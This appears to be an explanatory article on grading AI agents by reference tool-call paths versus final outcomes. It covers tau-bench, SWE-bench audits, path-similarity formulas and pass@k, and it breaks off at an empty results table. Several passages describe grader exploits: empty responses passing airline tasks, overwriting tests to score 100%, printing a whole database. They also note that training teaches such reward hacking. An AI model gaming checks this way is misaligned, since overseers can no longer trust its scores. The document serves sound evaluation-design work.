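# Grading AI Agents by Reference Path or by Outcome

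## Two ways to grade an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing a program or changing a customer's booking. People who build or buy agents need to know whether an attempt succeeded, and there are two broad ways to grade one. A grader can compare the agent's steps with a solution prepared beforehand, or it can inspect only the result. School examiners face the same choice in mathematics, where a pupil can reach the right number by a wrong method or make one slip in otherwise sound work.

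Agents act through tool calls, which are short structured messages that name a function and fill in its arguments, such as a booking number and a new date. Ordinary software runs the function and returns a reply, which the model reads before it chooses its next step. Some tools only read data, while others write, for example by changing a record or cancelling an order. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks with it and calls tools that read and write a database of shop orders or flight reservations. A written policy sets out what the agent may do.

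A trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of one attempt at a task, including its messages, tool calls and replies. A reference path is a sequence of steps that solves the task and serves as the standard of comparison. LangChain, which publishes an open-source package for testing agents, describes the basic procedure, in which the developer hard-codes a reference path for a given input and the software compares the run with it step by step. A path score is a grade based on how similar the two are, and there are several formulas for computing it.

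Most tasks can be solved in more ways than the one the reference path records. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) describes a dataset that gives only one correct trajectory for each request, although others are valid, and says that writing them all down would be prohibitively expensive. *DynSTEER* (2026) finds that most existing trajectory evaluators also rely on a single path.

An outcome check grades only the result, which may be the final answer, the final state of the environment, or whether a set of tests passes. The result is what actually happened, whatever the agent reports. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Yao and colleagues use an outcome check that compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one that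 correct handling would have left, and also looks for any facts that the customer needed to hear.

### Four runs of one task

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight to another date. The airline's one firm rule of procedure is that the agent must verify the customer's identity before it opens or changes a booking. The reference path has four calls. `verify_identity` checks who the customer is, `get_booking` opens the reservation, `search_flights` lists flights on the new date, and `change_flight`, the only call that writes to the database, moves the booking.

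| Run | Tool calls, in order | Booking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | `verify_identity`, `get_booking`, `search_flights`, `change_flight` | Moved to the requested date |
| B | `verify_identity`, `search_flights`, `get_booking`, `check_fare_rules`, `change_flight` | Moved to the requested date |
| C | `get_booking`, `search_flights`, `change_flight` | Moved to the requested date |
| D | `verify_identity`, `get_booking`, `search_flights`, `change_flight` with a wrong date | Moved to the wrong date |

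Run A repeats the reference. In Run B, the agent searches for flights before it opens the booking, which does no harm because the customer has already given the route and date. As an extra precaution, it looks up whether the ticket allows changes. Run C leaves out the identity check. Run D has the right calls in the right order, but the last call has one wrong argument.

Real tests contain such rules. The retail policy in τ-bench requires the agent to authenticate every customer at the start of the conversation, even one who has already supplied a user ID. Its airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket and includes a notice that the booking software will not enforce this, so the agent has to check before it calls the software. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents at a fictional bank, is stricter. Its agent may read nothing back to a caller until the security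 answers match, and the grading covers both whether the agent verified the caller before taking any action and whether it kept the information private.

### Which runs deserve to pass

If all that matters is that the flight moved to the right day, Runs A, B and C pass and Run D fails. There are good reasons to grade this way. Customers do not read tool logs, and Anthropic reports that agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers had not thought of. Run B is a mild example. Anthropic considers checks on a fixed sequence of tool calls too rigid and often prefers to grade what the agent produced.

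A compliance officer would sort the runs differently. Run C fails, because the agent opened and changed a booking for a person it had not identified. Run D passes, at least on the one rule the example contains, since getting a date wrong is a mistake of another kind. (A fuller policy could complicate this. Yao and colleagues also require the agent to list the details of a change and obtain an explicit yes. Under that rule the verdict on Run D would turn on which date the agent read out to the customer, and a list of tool calls does not contain that.)

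The skipped identity check in Run C matters even though it did no harm in the test, where the simulated customer really was the person who made the booking. Airlines verify identity to catch the rare impostor, and a correct database after a call from an honest customer doesn't show how the agent would treat a dishonest one.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often outcome and process grades differ by testing seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In its opening example, two agents file the same dispute over a bank transaction and leave identical records, but one omits a notice that American banking rules require in that case. Of 840 runs, 69.3% passed the outcome check and only 13.8% passed both checks, so four in five of the runs that reached the right result failed on process. Part of this gap comes from strict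 marking, because a single failed checklist item fails the run on process, and a language model judges some of the items. Yu and colleagues also say that a failed process grade does not establish that anyone broke the law. Still, a great deal of the marking would have to be too strict to explain the whole gap.

A rule can also make a reference path wrong. If the airline had required a fare lookup before every change, the reference path would have broken that policy, and only Run B of the four runs would have complied.

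Skill is harder to judge, because a claim about skill also covers tasks the agent has not yet attempted. Run A might come from an agent that understands the job or from one that repeats memorised steps, and the trajectory would look the same. Outcome checks have the same problem, because they give equal credit to answers the agent derived and answers it recalled, as *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) points out. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. Some airline tasks in τ-bench ask for something the policy forbids, so the correct final database is an unchanged one. A trivial agent that returned empty responses showed no skill, but it left the database in the correct state and passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024.

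Run D raises the opposite problem. The agent evidently knew the procedure and made one mistake, so many examiners would want to give it partial credit. Anthropic recommends this for a similar case, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. But one run is weak evidence of ability or inability, since an agent that produced Run D could well produce Run A on another attempt. In the retail half of τ-bench, GPT-4o completed about 61% of tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task on all eight attempts was below 25%.

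Runs A, B and C pass when graded on the result, and Runs A, B and D pass when graded on compliance. One attempt each is not enough to judge skill clearly. A grader that required an exact match with the reference path would pass only Run A, which does not fit any of these three purposes. Exact matching makes sense when the steps must follow a set order. LangChain recommends its strictest comparison for such cases, for instance when an agent must look up a policy before it authorises an action.

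### Two kinds of grading error

A false rejection is a valid solution that the grader marks as wrong, and a false acceptance is an unacceptable solution that the grader marks as right. Failing Run B would be a false rejection on any of the readings above. Passing Run C is a false acceptance if the grade measures compliance, but not if it measures the result.

To count such errors, researchers need a verdict that does not come from the grader. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used labels from two people, who judged 120 runs from the successor to τ-bench without seeing any automatic grade. Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 runs in the study. The benchmark's own check compares the final database and the required actions with a stored answer. Measured against the human labels for whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly, this check falsely accepted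 7.0% of runs and falsely rejected 11.2%.

Those figures are shares of all runs, so they are lower than the error rates within each group. Human labelers marked about 57% of runs correct, which means the check rejected roughly one in five correct runs and accepted roughly one in six incorrect ones. Published error rates use both kinds of denominator, and comparing them across studies without checking which one each study uses leads to bad conclusions.

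The same errors have different consequences when the grader helps to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that supply them with training tasks, report that developers use the same tasks and graders for training and benchmarking, and also to collect successful runs for a model to imitate. An employee of one start-up said demand for training was ten to twenty times demand for benchmarks. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to scoring functions that return a number between 0 and 1, also covers both testing and further training of a model, though the company is now retiring the feature.

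In a benchmark, wrongly accepting Run C slightly inflates the reported score. In training, it rewards the agent for skipping the identity check, so the agent will skip it more often. Wrongly rejecting Run B discourages the agent from looking up the fare rules. Training also searches for behavior that scores well, so the agent can develop a habit of exploiting a grading flaw that ordinary runs seldom trigger. Researchers call this reward hacking.

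### What the score is evidence of

This is a question of validity, which AERA, APA and NCME's *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), the joint handbook of three American professional bodies, defines as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular purpose. On this view, an outcome check can be valid only for a particular interpretation and purpose. Whether a pass on the flight task is good evidence that the customer got the right flight is a separate question from whether it is good evidence that the agent follows the airline's rules.

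The distinctions that separate the four runs are old ones in assessment research. *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (Messick, 1992) distinguishes between a performance and the product it leaves behind, and between assessing a performance for its own sake and assessing it as a sign of competence. *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity* (Messick, 1994) adds that assessors mostly use performances to judge knowledge or skill. Benchmark scores for agents are usually used this way too, since few people care about the simulated tasks themselves, such as handling a customer's flight.

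Messick named two main threats to such judgements, and each grading method faces one of them in the flight example. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. An outcome check used to measure compliance has this defect because the final database is the same whether or not the agent does the identity check. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores vary with something unrelated to the quality being measured. A path score used to measure success has this defect if it drops when the agent searches for flights before opening the booking.

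Two recent works apply the argument to agents. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) uses the measurement theorist Michael Kane's idea that a chain of inferences connects a performance to a conclusion, and that each link needs its own support. It stresses that a score is no evidence about any part of the work that the grader did not check. Zhu and colleagues name two of the links, outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity holds when a positive grade means that the agent completed the task, and task validity holds when only an agent with the intended ability can complete it. Their empty-response agent violated task validity because it completed the task without that ability.

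Compared with Im's human labels, the benchmark's check is good evidence of whether an agent handled a request correctly but poor evidence of whether it complied with the policy. The check agreed with the annotators on correct handling in 81.8% of runs, but on compliance in only 65.3%. A rule that always answers "compliant" would have agreed with them in 68.8%, though the sample is too small to tell whether the check is better or worse than that rule. The labels may also explain some of the low agreement on compliance, since the annotators, working from the same policy document, at first agreed with each other in only 65% of runs, and in 74% after they met to settle their criteria.

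## Comparing a run with one reference path

The simplest path score is exact match, which is 1 if the run's list of tool calls is identical to the reference path's and 0 otherwise. Looser rules allow extra calls, missing calls or a different order. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* and Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, both guides to commercial testing services, define exact, in-order and any-order match in almost the same way. Classmethod's *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations* describes Amazon's service, which also has exact-order and in-order rules.

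In-order match passes a run that contains every reference call in the reference order, whatever else the agent did in between. It allows the extra fare lookup in Run B, but Run B still fails because the agent searched for flights before it opened the booking. Any-order match also ignores order, so Run B passes. Run C fails under both rules because it is missing the identity check.

LangChain calls any-order match "superset" because the run must contain at least the reference calls. Its unordered mode also ignores order but allows no extra calls. Its subset mode lets a run omit reference calls but not add others. LangChain offers subset mode as a check on efficiency, but it is a poor check on anything else. Run C passes it and Run B fails, and an agent that made no calls would also pass.

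| Rule (tool names only) | What it forgives | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| In-order | Extra calls | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Unordered | Different order | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Any-order (superset) | Extra calls, different order | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Subset | Missing calls, different order | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

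The verdicts depend at least as much on what the developer puts in the reference. The airline's rule does not concern the flight search, so a developer could drop `search_flights` and keep only `verify_identity`, `get_booking` and `change_flight`. In-order match against this shorter reference passes Runs A, B and D and fails Run C, which is how the compliance officer sorted them. However, an agent that opened the booking, verified the customer and then opened the booking again would also pass, because in-order match ignores extra calls. Google Cloud also has a check for whether one named tool appears anywhere in the run. Checking for `verify_identity` would catch Run C, but it would miss an agent that verified the customer after changing the flight.

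### Graded scores

Pass-or-fail grading gives no credit for a run that is nearly right. *AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on questions that each need several different tools at once. The model got every call right on 80% of the questions, but its average F1, which also gives credit for partly correct answers, was 0.905.

Most graded scores start from the number of calls in the run that match a call in the reference. Let *m* be that number, *p* the number of calls in the run and *r* the number in the reference. Precision, *m*/*p*, is the share of the agent's calls that belong to the reference. Recall, *m*/*r*, is the share of the reference that the agent carried out. F1, 2*m*/(*p* + *r*), is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and lies nearer the lower of the two. Jaccard overlap, *m*/(*p* + *r* − *m*), divides the matches by the combined size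 of the two lists, counting each matched pair once. It always ranks runs in the same order as F1, so reporting both adds little.

Unlike these formulas, the longest common subsequence (LCS) takes order into account. It is the longest series of calls that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Agent WARPP*, a 2025 study of how well agents follow set workflows, reports its length as a share of the reference calls. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. In an example from *CostBench* (2025), the reference uses tools 1 and 2 and the agent uses tools 3, 4 and 5. Two substitutions and a deletion turn the agent's list into the reference, so the distance is 3. Dividing by the length of the longer list, also 3, gives 1, the worst possible value.

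The table below gives these scores for the flight example, where *L* is the length of the LCS and *e* is the edit distance. In the last column, two calls match only if their arguments agree.

| Score | Formula | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D, names only | Run D, with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | *m*/*p* | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Recall | *m*/*r* | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
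| F1 | 2*m*/(*p* + *r*) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Jaccard overlap | *m*/(*p* + *r* − *m*) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.60 |
| LCS share | *L*/*r* | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Normalised edit distance (0 is best) | *e*/max(*p*, *r*) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

F1 barely separates Run B from Run C. They tie on LCS share because each keeps three of the four reference calls in order, so that score does not distinguish Run B's harmless swap of the lookups from Run C's skipped identity check. Edit distance is worse because it places Run C closer to the reference. Run C needs only one insertion to match it, while Run B needs two edits.

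The open-source package described in Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators* computes F1 from the LCS, with *L* in place of *m*. Run B then scores 0.67 and Run C 0.86, so a pass mark of 0.8 would fail Run B, which is harmless, and pass Run C, which has no identity check. Pydantic calls this score "in-order", but Google Cloud uses that name for a pass-or-fail rule under which both runs score 0, so a published "in-order" figure means little without its formula. The two also differ on "any-order", where only Pydantic deducts for extra calls.

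Recall, at least when it ignores arguments, is the only score in the table that sorts the four runs by compliance. That is partly luck, because the fault in Run C was an omission. An agent that made all four reference calls and then cancelled another of the customer's bookings would also have a recall of 1. All of these formulas weight every call equally, and a list of calls doesn't show which calls are mandatory or which order matters.

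### When two calls count as the same

Run D gets a perfect score if only tool names are compared, but comparing arguments as well lowers its F1 to 0.75, the lowest of the four runs. Google Cloud's sample data contain a similar mistake, in which the reference switches off device 2 and the agent switches off device 3. Toolkits differ in whether they would detect this. By default, LangChain treats two calls as equal only if their arguments match, while AWS takes the expected trajectory as a list of tool names.

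Exact comparison of arguments also creates false rejections, since "NY" and "New York" are different strings. Software can convert the arguments to a standard form before comparing them. It can also check each argument against a list of accepted values, as the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard does, or check only the arguments the developer has specified, as Pydantic does by default.

*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) combines three ways of comparing calls. Its benchmark has 1,000 travel requests built on functions from Booking.com, and it accepts a call as equivalent to a reference call if the two are identical, if they return the same response, or if GPT-4o judges that their arguments mean the same thing. For example, two hotel searches can return the same response when one specifies one adult and the other omits the number, because the default is one. Comparing responses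 usefully avoids arguments about wording, but it could accept a search for the wrong date if neither search found any rooms.

A grader can also give partial credit within a call. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which uses path similarity as a training reward, gives 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 for the right argument names and 0.3 for the right values. A call to the wrong tool earns nothing, since matching arguments are meaningless when the tool is wrong. The last call of Run D would earn 0.7 and the whole run 0.925, which is generous given that the agent booked the customer on the wrong day.

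Before comparing arguments, the software must pair the agent's calls with the reference calls. In the flight example each tool appears once, so the pairing is obvious. Suppose instead that the reference contains one flight search on any date and another on 12 May, and the agent searches 12 May first and 13 May second. A greedy procedure takes the reference calls in order and gives each the first unused agent call that fits. It pairs the any-date search with 12 May, which leaves no match for the second reference call, and so marks a correct run as incomplete. Maximum bipartite matching finds a pairing that matches as many calls as possible, which in this case is both.

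Arora and colleagues read the scoring code of eight evaluation packages and benchmarks and found greedy pairing in three of them, including LangChain's. Greedy pairing can go wrong only when one call fits several different reference calls, so requiring exactly equal arguments avoids the problem. Zhong and colleagues instead convert each call into a vector that represents its text, choose the pairing with the highest total similarity, and only then test whether the paired calls are equivalent.

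Scores also depend on what the software records as a call. Pydantic leaves out failed attempts by default, so an agent that called `change_flight` three times with errors and then succeeded has the same record as one that succeeded on the first try. If the log is missing, Pydantic returns a failing score, whereas the library by Arora and colleagues marks the run as unscored. Reporting the run as unscored seems better, since a logging failure is not evidence of how the agent performed.

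### What path scores do well

Path comparison is most useful for finding where a run went wrong. An outcome check on Run D shows that the booking is wrong, while a comparison with the reference points to the date in the fourth call. *GRAFT* (2026), a study of tool planning, measures how far a model follows the reference before its first error. Zhong and colleagues sorted the errors in their benchmark by type. Wrong argument values made up 78.8% of the errors of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. About a fifth of the errors of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from answering before they had made all the required calls. These problems need different fixes, and a success rate alone would not distinguish them. However, the first departure from a reference is not always an error, as in Run B, which departs at its second call without making a mistake.

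Path matching also works well for regression tests. *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), recommends it for checking that an update has not changed the agent's tool calls on established cases, and for workflows that require certain calls in a certain order. Microsoft also recommends its version for regression testing. The developer already has a run that worked and wants to know whether anything has changed, which is much easier to determine than whether an unfamiliar run is good. ADK's default of exact match suits this purpose, and a false alarm takes a few minutes to check in the log.

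Path scores are also inexpensive to compute and repeatable. Pydantic's evaluators never call a language model and give the same run the same score every time, so developers can run them on every case in every experiment. Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* uses a model judge, but gives it the exact, in-order and any-order rules as tools to make its scores more consistent.

### What a reference costs

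Writing the references takes the most work. Zhong and colleagues first had GPT-4o draft 1,000 requests with sequences of calls, but many drafts failed at the first step. A senior annotator took 100 of the more complete ones, rewrote the requests, corrected the calls and cut each sequence to the shortest that would fulfill the request. GPT-4o then varied the places, dates and other details to produce nine more requests from each, and junior annotators filled in the arguments.

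Much of that work went into removing other correct answers. Two of the functions could each supply a city's coordinates, so the annotators never offered them together. When a search for New York returned several location codes, for the centre, the airports and so on, they kept one and deleted the others. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B generally needed one to three more steps than the shortest path, while GLM-4-Long averaged only 0.13 more.

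References can also become outdated when tools change. If the airline merged `get_booking` and `search_flights` into one function, every competent run would fail against the old reference until somebody rewrote it. LangChain recommends trajectory tests for catching regressions when developers change prompts, tools or models. But because changing the tools can also break the references, a developer who sees a test fail afterwards has to work out whether the agent or the test is at fault.

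Data go out of date even when the tools stay the same. The instructions for varying the ComplexFuncBench requests specify dates in November and December 2024, and hotels no longer sell rooms for those dates. The benchmark avoids this problem by replaying the responses stored with the reference path, so an agent gets a useful reply only when its call is equivalent to a reference call. Any other well-formed call returns a fixed error message. An agent that takes a different valid path can therefore lose a mark and also be unable to finish the task.

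### Benchmarks that keep one path

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent benchmark to use path scoring, with 5,670 requests and 1,228 working tools in ten fields such as travel, finance and music. Most reference paths use between three and ten tools. Some requests need independent calls, which can be made in any order, and others need a chain in which each call uses the output of an earlier one. Exact match compares only the tool names, a separate measure compares the arguments, and a model judge marks the final answer.

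He and colleagues give two reasons for scoring the path. A wrong final answer does not show whether the agent chose the wrong tool, called tools in the wrong order or filled in the wrong arguments. A model can also answer correctly from memory after calling the wrong tools, which inflates a score meant to measure tool use. To justify using a single reference path, they removed tools that duplicated one another, such as overlapping flight-search tools. Zhong and colleagues give a similar reason for their benchmark and add that checking only the final state makes results partly random.

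The results show that the path score can be informative but is hard to interpret. Exact match for Claude 4 fell from 84.6% on plainly worded requests to 44.5% on indirect ones, where the user hints at what is needed ("hotels with good record" instead of "sort hotels by review score"). Across models, exact match fell most sharply as the path grew from three tools to five. But on indirect requests that needed independent calls, GPT-5 mini matched the reference on only 15.5% and still gave the right final answer on 38.0%. So on at least 22.5% of those requests, more than half of the ones it answered correctly, it must have used a set of tools that differed from the reference. It may have answered some from memory or made an extra call on others, and the judge may have been lenient. He and colleagues count redundant calls as failures because they add delay and expense, which are reasonable to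 measure, but a run with a redundant call can still give the user the right answer.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) uses TRAJECT-Bench to study agents that learn across tasks, but notes that the benchmark mainly tests one-shot prediction, in which the model receives all the tool descriptions in its prompt. The study adapts the benchmark by hiding the tools behind a search function and replaying stored results, so that the agent can try again after a wrong call.

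Grading against a single path is easiest to defend when the benchmark tests the path itself. CostBench requires the cheapest plan, so a longer route to the same end is a worse answer. *Agent WARPP* (2025) tests adherence to a workflow, so a departure from the prescribed steps is a failure by definition. Neither reason applies to most travel and shopping requests in the other benchmarks, where users would be content with any route that worked.

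Some recent studies keep a reference path without requiring the agent to copy it. Alongside exact match, *GRAFT* reports whether each step in a plan respects the dependencies between tools, which can show that a plan is workable even if it differs from the reference. *DynSTEER* replaces the single path with a graph of milestones. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) gives the reference to a GPT-4o judge and tells it to treat the path as one possible solution, accepting different tools or a different order of steps if they satisfy the task. The judge still deducts marks for invalid arguments, missing required steps and stopping too early.

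## Checking only the result

Grading the flight task by its result requires two copies of the airline's database, one as the agent left it and one as it should be. τ-bench creates the second copy by resetting the database and carrying out a stored list of correct actions, then compares the two copies. The run fails if any record differs or if a text search of the agent's messages doesn't find a required fact.

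Runs A, B and C pass and Run D fails, because only the `change_flight` call affects the comparison. Lookups and `verify_identity` don't change the database, so no comparison of final databases can accept Run B's harmless reordering and still reject Run C's missing identity check. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) point out in *Beyond Task Completion* that an agent can make up a confirmation or misstate the policy without losing marks. The check also misses a booking the agent opened unnecessarily and a change it made and then reversed.

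It does catch unwanted writes. An agent that also cancelled another of the customer's bookings would keep its perfect recall score but fail here. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares the whole environment before and after the run to detect changes to unrelated files or messages. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, has separate tests for unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

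Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, counted how many more or fewer reads and writes each τ-bench run made than the reference. With Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by 96%, and each extra or missing read cut them by 19%. They conclude that failures come mainly from writes. The grading partly explains this result, because an extra write usually changes the final database and an extra read never does.

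A grader can also test single facts about the final state. *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain in which the customer has a simulated phone and the agent must talk the customer through repairing it. The grader runs short functions called assertions, such as one that checks whether the phone has service. For every fault, the designers wrote a function that creates it, the calls that repair it, and the assertions that must hold afterwards. Software then confirms that the assertions hold after all the repairs are made, but not before. Any repair that restores service passes, even if it also changes the customer's plan, unless an assertion covers the plan. The newest version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026), adds a bank with 698 policy documents and still grades the bank tasks by the updates to a simulated database.

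### Tests on a code patch

SWE-bench gives an agent a software repository and the text of an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or a missing feature. The agent edits the code, and the grader runs tests on the edited version. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests, both hidden from the agent, that the edited code must pass. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human developers fixed the issue and passed afterwards, so they check that the agent has fixed it too. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the developers' fix, so they check that the agent has not broken anything else.

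The tests do not show how the agent found the fix or whether another developer could maintain it. They also miss any behaviour they do not exercise. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) notes that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their fix. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks something covered by another test file.

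### Websites, devices and final answers

Agents that operate a browser or a desktop need other checks. WebArena, a test of browser tasks, checks the address and content of the final page. For tasks that change data, Anthropic explains, it also checks the stored data, for example to confirm that an order exists and not just that a confirmation appeared. OSWorld covers whole operating systems, and its scripts inspect files, application settings, databases and elements of the screen. These checks don't show how the agent reached the result, and the scripts can go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered the measured score of the agent they tested by 28 percentage points.

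When the result is a piece of text, the grader compares it with a stored answer. Exact matching rejects equivalent answers. In CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the stored answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 95% after Anthropic corrected this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up. Searching for the answer inside a longer reply can accept wrong answers, since "not 42" contains "42". In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the grader looks for text copied straight from the database, and Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could pass these tasks by printing the entire database.

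### The reference inside the check

Each of these checks depends on its own reference, whether an expected database, a test suite or a stored answer. The check can reject valid results if that reference is too narrow, or accept bad ones if it is too loose.

Some τ-bench answer keys reject correct results, and others require wrong ones. In one airline task, the policy allowed a new booking with either no bags or three free ones, but the key accepted only the booking without bags. In another, the key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate that the policy forbade, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Some instructions told the simulated customer to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file and the key accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that inconsistencies limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and that errors in the keys limited them to about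 92% on the retail tasks.

After the keys were corrected and the vague instructions filled in, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, moving it ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which rose from 51.3% to 72.1%. The *Benchmark* page for these tasks on Princeton HAL's public leaderboard keeps only 26 of the original 50, leaving out those with wrong keys, keys that contradict the policy, ambiguous requests or dates already in the past.

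Zhu and colleagues used faults like these to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, then applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. The agent that returned empty responses and passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks would also pass 6% of the retail tasks. WebArena's model judge similarly marked an empty reply correct when the expected answer was "N/A".

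Other checks were too loose because they tested too few cases. The task in KernelBench is to write fast code for graphics processors. The benchmark compares the code's output with a correct program's on random numbers, but it never varied the data's shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without solving anything, and training can teach agents this kind of exploit.

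### What audits of code tests have found

SWE-bench takes its tests from the developers' own fixes, and developers write such tests to confirm one particular fix. In 2024, 93 programmers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks for OpenAI and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. This figure is probably too high, because a task was flagged if even one of its three reviewers objected. OpenAI kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

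Problems remained even in that set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, of which 59.4% had serious faults. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that enforced details the issue never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that used another name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features that were not in the issue. These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with. The audit found about 82 seriously faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

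Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two model judges to look for overly specific tests across entire benchmarks. They flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To check whether the failed patches were any good, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests, then regraded 2,186 of the patches. Of these, 61% passed, though some may have passed only because the new tests were too weak. When the same model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

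Loose tests are harder to notice, because nobody has an obvious reason to investigate a pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that leniency was the most common fault. One task asked for a way to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both of its tests supplied one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, some by strict tests and others by lenient ones. It also withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu also cite the SWE-ABS project, whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 Verified submissions.

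Two audits measured both kinds of error. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports one by Datacurve, which promotes a rival benchmark. Datacurve used a model's verdicts as the standard and found that Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They counted an error only if they could reproduce it by running code. In 55% of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected an alternative fix that followed the issue, although models still decided whether that fix was reasonable. On the tasks left after this audit, 26.1% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. Those patches came from a small model, and a stronger one would probably produce fewer wrong patches that pass.

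A zero pass rate may therefore mean the task is faulty. In a sample of the original SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those the small model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that its researchers found 28 defects in their own graders while building a coding benchmark. Of these defects, 24 rejected valid work and 2 accepted bad work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

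Narrow tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the issue alone. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Such an outcome check has much the same problem as a path score, because it measures how closely the agent's work resembles one recorded solution.

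### Success over repeated attempts

Two statistics describe how an agent's results vary between attempts at the same task. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

With *p* = 0.75 and three attempts, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. Anthropic recommends the first for tools where one success is enough and the second for agents that deal with customers, who expect the agent to work every time.

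To estimate pass@*k* and pass^*k* for a task, researchers run it *n* times, count the successes *c*, and consider all C(*n*, *k*) possible groups of *k* attempts. The estimate of pass@*k* is the fraction of groups with at least one success, 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*). The estimate of pass^*k* is the fraction in which every attempt succeeds, C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*). If an agent succeeds on three of four attempts, those four attempts form six pairs. All six contain at least one success and three contain two, so pass@2 is 1 and pass^2 is 0.5. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

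Cao and colleagues ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks four times. The table compares their measurements with the values expected if every task were equally hard for the model.

| Model | Success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
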